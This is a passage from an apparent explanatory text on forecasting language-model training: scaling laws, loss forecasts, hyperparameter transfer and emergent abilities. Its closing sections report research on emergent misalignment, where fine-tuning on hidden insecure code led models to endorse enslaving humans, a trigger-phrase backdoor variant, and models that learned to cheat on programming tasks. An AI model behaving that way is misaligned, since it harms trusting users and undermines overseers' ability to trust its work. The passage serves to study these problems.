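Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the earlier words of a text don't fully determine the next one. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

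Hoffmann and colleagues used a program to search for the five constants that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss across all the runs. They gave less weight to runs far from the curve, and started the search from 4,500 different points because such a search can get stuck on a poor answer. They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

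For a model with N = 70 billion parameters and D = 1.4 trillion training tokens, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,517. The size term is then 406.4/4,870 ≈ 0.083, the data term is 410.7/2,517 ≈ 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. Doubling both N and D takes about four times the computation and reduces the two terms to 0.066 and 0.134, for a loss of about 1.89. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of 14.4 per cent for the right token, and a loss of 1.89 to 15.1 per cent.

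Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the loss formula gives about 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same amount of computation. They trained Chinchilla, with the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of the example, and it predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied test collection.

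### Errors in the first estimates

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a graph in the original paper, working out each loss from the colour of its point. Their constants differ from the published ones, especially for the data term.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
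| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss after doubling both | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| Best model size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Their search program had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. The averages were so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit, as the original team has confirmed. Stopping early also made the estimates look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model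 size to the budget. A range that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500.

The re-fit hardly changes the predicted losses, but it does change the recommended model size. The best split of a computing budget between model size and training text makes a·A/N^a equal to b·B/D^b, because otherwise shifting a little computation from one to the other would lower the loss. For Chinchilla, the re-fitted constants give 0.0283 and 0.0275, so its split was close to the best. The original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter and theirs about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen that ratio using two other methods, whose results the re-fit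 supports. In the re-fit, a and b are also nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this makes the best ratio almost the same for every budget.

The higher value of E leaves less to gain from larger models. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the lowest possible value with the original constants, but only 0.16 above it with the new ones. Two sets of constants can therefore give very similar predictions for a model near the measured range and different predictions for much larger ones.

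### Forecasts of large runs

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, then its most capable model. OpenAI fitted a formula, a power of the training computation plus a constant, to models that had used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The loss was measured on a collection of OpenAI's own program code that had been kept out of the training data. OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate and showed the match on a graph, but it withheld the model's size and training computation, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

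In 2026, Marin, a project that publishes its models and training records, ran a more open test with a set of models called Delphi, which it describes in *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The team used runs with 1/300 of the computation to forecast the loss of the largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, and recorded the forecast in advance. Marin reports that the final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast. That error is small enough for the forecast to be useful in choosing between designs, since quadrupling the computation in the worked example lowered the loss by 2.4 per cent.

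The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted the same kind of formula to networks that process particle-collision data, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much computation as any in the fit. The predicted losses were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at most.

A small percentage error in the loss can make a prediction look more accurate than it is, because most of the loss is the constant E, which training cannot remove. In the worked example, E makes up 87 per cent of the loss, so a 1 per cent error in the loss is an error of about 8 per cent in the part that a developer can reduce.

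Developers can also forecast a run's final loss during training to help them decide whether to stop early. When they plot suitably rescaled loss against the fraction of training completed, models of different sizes can follow nearly the same curve. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) tested forecasts made by extending this curve. In three cases out of four, their errors were much smaller than those from using the current loss as the forecast. The method failed badly for a model with 1.7 billion parameters that processed very large batches of text at each step. Random variation distorted the first 60 per cent of that run, and smoothing the data helped only a little.

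Forecasts are also harder when text is scarce and developers have to use it repeatedly. The Hoffmann formula predicts that a larger model always has a lower loss for the same D, but a large network that sees the same text many times can memorise it and do worse on new text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses a formula that allows for repetition, fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters. The typical error was about 8 per cent for models 2 to 20 times larger, with up to 64 passes through the text, compared with 5 per cent on the runs used in the fit. The paper presents this as a clean transfer across scales. The formula may be accurate enough to show roughly how much more text would help, but it is far less precise than Marin's forecast.

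### Why a good fit can forecast badly

A small error in an exponent has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of the computation and that a developer's estimate of the exponent is off by 0.01. The forecast of the reducible part will be off by a factor of 300^0.01, or about 6 per cent, with 300 times the computation, and by about 10 per cent with 10,000 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the developer usually has to estimate the irreducible part, E, as well, which adds uncertainty because a mistake in E also distorts the estimate of the exponent.

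A close fit to existing runs is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict runs far outside their range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When the researchers fitted it only to the runs that used less computation and predicted the rest, the errors grew with the gap in computation. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar result for another set of runs, with errors about three times as large on the most distant runs as within the fitted range. An alternative formula in which model size and data interact did only slightly better in that test. When fitted to an L-shaped selection of model sizes and data amounts, however, it cut the error on the most distant runs to about a sixth.

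The training recipe can change the answer as much as the formula does. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, the step size η, which developers usually lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so the rate was still high partway through a long run. The loss at that point was worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation curves slightly as models grow. In a comparison on an equal computing budget, the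 model size that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gave the lower loss.

It is less clear how much the choice of text matters. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with web pages alone and with program code alone, and found exponents for the best model size of 0.50 and 0.53 respectively. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cites a much bigger difference for Gopher's budget, with a best size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of text and 73 billion on another, but most of that difference was probably a fitting error. The two figures come from different methods, and the first becomes 72 billion with the constants as later corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues. However, Besiroglu and colleagues mention other work in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text.

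Changing the training objective can change the best design even if the exponents stay the same. Diffusion language models learn to restore missing tokens throughout a text instead of always predicting the next one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that their best size and amount of text also grow at equal rates. But for the same budget, they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule prescribes, and a correspondingly smaller model. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected losses from 485 published models and found that scaling curves also differ between model families.

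Some curves also bend. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes a formula made of several smoothly joined power laws, and reports that it fits and extrapolates a wide range of tasks, including arithmetic, where the curves have inflection points that a single power law can't reproduce. The extra flexibility helps when the small runs already show signs of a bend, but if the bend lies entirely beyond the largest run, researchers can't locate it from the data.

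### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

A forecast of the loss is useful only if the developers can train the large network as well as they trained the small ones. They have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and a poor choice can ruin a run. They can try dozens of values on a small network but not on a very large one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed rules, called maximal update parametrisation, for carrying the settings over from a small network to a large one.

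The rules follow from how sums behave as a network gets wider. In a layer of width n, each neuron adds up n products of an input and a weight. Builders usually start the weights as random numbers with a typical size of 1/√n. The products have random signs and partly cancel, so the sum stays about the same size whatever n is. The weight changes made by a training step are related to the inputs, so their effects tend to add up instead. Adam, a widely used training method, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so one step can change the sum by an amount proportional to n·η.

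If n rises from 256 to 4,096, the same η has about 16 times the effect, so a learning rate that suited the narrow network may make training unstable. Under maximal update parametrisation, the developer divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by 16. The input layer keeps its old rate, because the number of inputs to each of its neurons has not changed, and the output layer gets smaller starting weights or a smaller multiplier. Each step then changes the signals in every layer by about the same amount at any width, so the best setting for the narrow network should be close to the best for the wide one.

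This argument covers only width. It doesn't cover longer training or changes in the data, and a deeper network needs further rules. Marin's recipe for Delphi uses a related set of rules with a separate correction for the length of training. The correction multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a run of 600 billion tokens, this correction alone reduces the learning rate to about a fifth.

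Reusing a smaller model's training recipe can also work fairly well. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model largely with the recipe it had used for an 8-billion-parameter one, and most of the recipe carried over. But the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team had to change the recipe during the run. A scaling law fitted to the final losses of stable runs would not predict this instability.

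Predicting how much poor hyperparameters will raise the loss is harder than predicting the loss with the best ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares several formulas that include the hyperparameters. All of them improved on a formula that used only model size and data, but none predicted the losses across different hyperparameters as accurately as an ordinary scaling law predicted the loss with the best ones. A forecast based on good tuning may therefore be wrong if the developers can't find the right hyperparameters for the large network.

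### Networks of infinite width

Mathematicians can derive the result of training one kind of idealised network without actually training it. They let the width of its layers grow towards infinity, much as physicists treat a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules.

A small change in a weight changes the network's output f(x) on input x in proportion to a slope, ∂f(x)/∂w. For two inputs x and x′, multiply the slopes of f(x) and f(x′) for each weight and add up the products over all the weights. The total, K(x, x′), measures how far a training step on x′ will move the output on x. If the training examples are x₁, x₂ and so on, with correct answers y₁, y₂ and so on, and training reduces the squared error in very small steps, the output changes at the rate

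df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

K is called the neural tangent kernel. In an ordinary network it changes during training, because the slopes depend on the weights. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, K settles to a fixed function as the width grows. This function depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights. With K fixed, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. With a single training example and K(x₁, x₁) = k, the error on it after time t is e^(−kt) times the starting error. With many examples, certain combinations of the errors shrink exponentially, each at its own rate. Someone who knows K and the training examples can calculate the output on any new input at any point in training.

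This is a full derivation from the design, but it leaves out much of what makes language models work. K stays fixed because each weight moves so little that the network's internal features, the patterns its neurons respond to, hardly change, whereas a language model learns features for grammar and meaning during training. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) therefore consider theories with fixed features to be of limited help with such models. The calculation also becomes impractical as the dataset grows, since a million training examples require a table of a trillion values of K.

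Maximal update parametrisation gives a different infinite-width limit, in which the features change during training. Its name refers to its aim of letting every layer change as much as possible without the signals growing out of control. This limit is closer to real networks, but in general nobody has an exact formula for the result of training. Developers use the parametrisation to carry over a learning rate from a narrower network to a wider one, but they still have to measure the loss.

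### Derivation or extrapolation

Fitting a scaling law is a form of testing that samples designs instead of inputs. Alvaro and colleagues also used simulated runs to calibrate their queue model, but they had derived its equations from how the server and its clients work. The scaling formula has a weaker foundation. Hoffmann and colleagues justified its three terms by separating the errors that come from limited size and limited training. Theory suggested exponents of about ½ for simple cases, but the fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28, so the forecast depends on measured exponents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a fitted power law "summarizes a regime; it does not identify the mechanism by itself."

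Cagnetta and colleagues have derived the data exponent b from the statistics of the text. In their theory, more training text lets a network use words further back. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls off roughly as 1/n^k for some constant k. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A network can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from this noise, so the greatest usable distance n* satisfies 1/(n*)^k ≈ 1/√D, which gives n* ≈ D^(1/(2k)). If k is 1, for example, four times as much text halves the noise and doubles the usable distance.

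A predictor that sees only the previous n tokens has an unavoidable extra loss, which falls roughly as 1/n^g for another constant g. Substituting n* for n gives an extra loss proportional to D^(−g/(2k)), so b = g/(2k). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on a collection of simple children's stories, where g was 0.325, and on Wikipedia articles, where it was 0.265. They trained networks of two common types from scratch, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rate, especially when the networks could read longer passages. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different values of n will fall on a single curve after rescaling. This is a stricter test than matching one slope, and the curves roughly did so.

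The derivation assumes that a network learns to use nearby words well before it runs out of distant ones. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and those with fixed features, so the architecture still matters. They also had to train networks to measure g, because there are far too many possible passages to count directly. Different architectures gave consistent values, which supports treating g as a property of the text, but the prediction still requires training a good model first. The theory covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, and it gives the exponent b but not the constants E and B, which are also needed to forecast the loss.

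*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It derives how vocabulary grows with text length, then how the unpredictability of text grows, and finally a scaling law, with an explicit assumption at each step. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which power laws appeared although the data contained none. Several mechanisms can produce a power law, so finding one in the losses does not show which mechanism is at work.

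Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such results are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers could use for prediction long before Newton explained them. They are optimistic partly because researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight at every step. They acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday practice and that developers found most training methods by trial and error. They prioritize accurate predictions of averages and other coarse quantities over strict worst-case bounds. Even if such a theory succeeds, it would forecast the loss better but would not provide the kind of guarantee over all inputs that the seL4 proof gives.

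## Predicting which abilities and dispositions training produces

A developer who can forecast a model's loss to within 0.2 per cent may still not know whether the model will be able to add. The loss is an average over many tokens, few of which depend on any one ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1. The typical probability of the right answer rises from under 1 per cent to 90 per cent, but the average loss falls by only about 0.00005. A forecast error of 0.2 per cent in a loss of 1.94 is about eighty times larger than this fall.

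A loss forecast is even less useful for predicting dispositions, meaning how a model tends to behave when it could behave in several ways. Two models with the same loss could differ in how often they deceive their users.

### Abilities that only larger models have

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. This definition compares models of different sizes, whereas Mogul's "emergent behaviour" concerns a whole and its parts.

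In many of these tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new question. One set of questions covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion scored far higher.

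A model's failure at a task also did not reliably predict that a larger model would fail. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed.

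Some methods of prompting and fine-tuning also helped only large models. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical problems only if the model had at least about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but a much larger model better. But other researchers soon got the same benefit with smaller models of a different type, so Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability needs a particular number of parameters.

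### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose that an answer is n tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that only a perfect answer counts. If the errors are independent, the probability of a perfect answer is pⁿ. For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

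| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

As p rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the model makes half as many individual errors but still gets nearly nine answers in ten wrong. Most of the improvement in its answers comes as p rises from 90 to 100 per cent. The formula is only an approximation because the errors in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

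"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used four models of the GPT-3 family and tasks that included adding two four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, accuracy on the longer sums jumped as the models got larger. The same answers improved smoothly with model size when they were scored by how many tokens had to be added, removed or replaced to correct them.

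The researchers also gave the models more questions. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so a small test can miss a weak ability. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

A multiple-choice test can produce a jump in marks even when the answer is a single token. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 49 to 51 per cent, the mark goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size and the mark depends only on whether that score has passed a threshold. The average mark also jumps if most questions pass the threshold at about the same model size, but rises gradually if they pass it at different sizes.

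In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared when answers were scored either by exact match or by whether the model ranked the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose in small networks trained to reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but an ability seemed to appear suddenly when they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

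### Why the jumps still matter

For many purposes a nearly correct answer is useless. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei argued that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. A jump in the share of perfect answers is therefore a real change for users, even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

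If the token formula were exact, a developer could calculate when whole answers would become reliable by measuring p on small models and extending its trend, but the forecast would have to be very accurate. If ℓ is the answer's loss per token, the chance of getting all n tokens right is about e^(−nℓ). An error of 0.01 in ℓ changes that chance by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.2, for a 20-token answer, and by a factor of e², or more than 7, for a 200-token answer.

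Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the answers for six of the BIG-Bench tasks. The loss fell with model size even among small models whose scores were still near chance, which supports the argument about scoring. But they pointed out that they could not predict from this the size at which the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, made the same objection to the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which doesn't explain when a given measure will show a sudden improvement.

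Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong option 1 per cent, with the rest spread over other possible text. A larger model might give them 4 and 5 per cent, and so get the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability.

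In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with five families of models and twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90 per cent of questions. When they compared the right answer's probability with those of the other options, this held for only about 40 per cent of questions, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options.

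Not all jumps disappear under smoother measures. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) said that some claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, but allowed that others might be real. Training could plausibly produce a real jump if a task needs several skills together and small models have room for only some of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

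### Loss as a threshold

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve sets of questions and tasks. Models with the same loss scored nearly the same, even if one was small and trained on a lot of text and the other was large and trained on less.

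On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Two of these four were exams, MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, and the other two were the same mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues rescored the exams by the probability given to the right answer, which is a continuous measure, and still found the threshold. The Brier score improved even while the loss was above 2.2, but they argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task.

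This result helps explain why size alone is a poor guide to a model's abilities. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did better on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because its developers trained it on more text and filtered the text better. A developer who knows the threshold for a task can also use a scaling law to estimate which model will cross it.

However, researchers can locate the threshold only by training a model that crosses it. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this architecture, tokenizer and mixture of training text. Du and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from the scores of models with higher losses.

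### Fine-tuning a small model to find the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict the loss at which a model's performance on a task jumps. They found that fine-tuning models on the task made the jump occur at a higher loss, and so in weaker models, and that using more examples moved it further. They therefore measured where the jump occurred with different numbers of examples and extrapolated to where it would occur with no fine-tuning.

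They described a model's score on a task as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on general text, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement starts, and A is how quickly the score then rises. For fine-tuning on D examples, they let E vary as k·(log D)^c + C, and fitted all the constants together. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

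The team fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of these versions still scored at or near chance on the four tasks. The team then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same series. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss, and some were much closer. A margin of 0.1 is loose, since quadrupling the computation in the Chinchilla example lowered the loss by only about 0.05.

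They then removed the best of the small models to test how far ahead the method could predict. The table shows how much more training computation the first successful model needed than the best model used for a correct prediction.

| Task | How far ahead the prediction worked |
| --- | --- |
| MMLU | 4.3 times the computation |
| Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
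| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extended about a thousandfold but only for tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve. They also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16 per cent. Using their formula, they estimated the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to check this against.

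The method also needs a known task and examples to train on. Snell and colleagues think it may work less well for models that must combine many skills to carry out long tasks. They also do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the network or only bring out an ability the network already has.

Another approach is to use more models, because five models spread over several orders of magnitude can make a steep but smooth curve look like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) pooled many published models and placed them on a common scale of general ability instead of size. On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. The researchers could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where the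 curve would become steep.

### How often a simple law works

These studies tested a few well-known tasks, but a developer choosing a new task would want to know how often performance follows any simple law. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a law relating loss to average performance over many tasks, but left predicting performance on individual tasks to future work.

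Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in that study individually. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no visible trend. Average performance can therefore fit a scaling law well even if most individual tasks do not, because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel out.

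The trends also depended on experimental details. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell as loss improved in one group's results but improved predictably in the other's. The groups had used different models and formatted the questions differently, and one had offered fewer answer choices. Measuring loss on program code instead of web pages also changed which training dataset appeared better for answering questions about a conversation.

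The figure of 39 per cent comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. Some of the irregular tasks might follow a law over a wider range of losses. On one reading test, there seemed to be no trend in one group's results because that group's models were too similar, but a trend appeared among the other group's more varied models. A developer would still have to confirm that a law holds for a particular task and setup before relying on it.

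### Different results from the same design

All these methods treat a model's score as a consequence of its design, but training the same design with a different random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices) produces a different network. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines how much this matters for abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to add and tested them on numbers of lengths not covered in training. The results across seeds formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned a method that worked on the new lengths and one of networks that had not.

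To check whether exact-match scoring caused the clusters, the researchers instead scored each answer by the highest loss on any single token, which changes smoothly as the network's predictions change. The results still formed two clusters, so thresholds in the scoring could not be the only cause.

Suppose that 10 per cent of random seeds produce a network with the ability at one model size, 40 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at a third. The average improves steadily, but someone who trains one network at each size may see two failures and then a success, which looks like a jump. Even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that the next network will have the ability. The experiment used small networks and an artificial task, and nobody can afford to train the largest language models hundreds of times to see whether they vary in the same way.

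Abrupt changes can also occur within a single training run without showing in the loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They report that its output changed quite suddenly from fragments to recognisable words, with no corresponding break in the loss curve. The result comes from one very small model, but it shows why a developer looking for a new ability needs a measure related to that ability.

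### Emergent misalignment

Someone testing a model's arithmetic knows which ability to look for, but *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a disposition that few people would have thought to test for. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They had removed comments and variable names that would have revealed the flaw.

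The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. Some of its answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice. Another language model graded the answers. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it classified about 20 per cent of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a longer list they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how widespread the behaviour was.

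The rate of misaligned answers varied greatly between models. It was roughly 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 added the newer GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers about half the time.

Betley and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data to find out what caused the effect.

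| Fine-tuning data | Result on the open questions |
| --- | --- |
| Secure code in reply to similar requests | No misaligned answers |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class | Almost no misaligned answers |
| Examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests | Far fewer misaligned answers, although the model accepted many more harmful requests |
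| Insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise | Misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present |

The second control is the most informative because the assistant writes the same code as in the original data, and only the user's reason for wanting it differs. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which exposes an unsuspecting user to harm in the original data. The third control shows that the model had not simply lost its training to refuse harmful requests.

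Before publication, the team also tested whether other people would have expected the result. They gave AI safety researchers a long list that mixed the real experimental results with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the project, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many might feel they had known all along. But the survey asked for ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, so it can't show how unlikely the researchers would have thought the result.

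Within months, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). It occurred in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so it requires neither training on code nor a large model. They later trained a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally, by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. This narrow solution needed a larger change in the weights to fit the examples equally well, so ordinary training tends to find the general solution, in which the model misbehaves on other subjects too.

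Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the network associated with morally dubious characters in its training text (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened this pattern. A language model has learned to continue text by many kinds of author, and someone who hides flaws in a trusting user's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. On this account, the model fits the examples by acting more like such a character in general. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect.

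If this account is right, the effect should weaken when the same bad behaviour no longer implies a bad character. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports a result of this kind. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. When their instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, they still learned to cheat but mostly did not become misaligned elsewhere. Developers can therefore anticipate some cases, but nobody has derived from the account why one model gives misaligned answers 5 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent.

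### Steady indices and surprising benchmarks

Forecasts of the whole field show a similar contrast between averages and particular results. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index of general ability. Its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. An update with data up to September 2026 put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024.

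The trend has been steady only since April 2024, when progress sped up. Epoch found that progress after that date was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Someone who extended the earlier trend from April 2024 to December 2025 would have expected a rise of about 13 points instead of 25.

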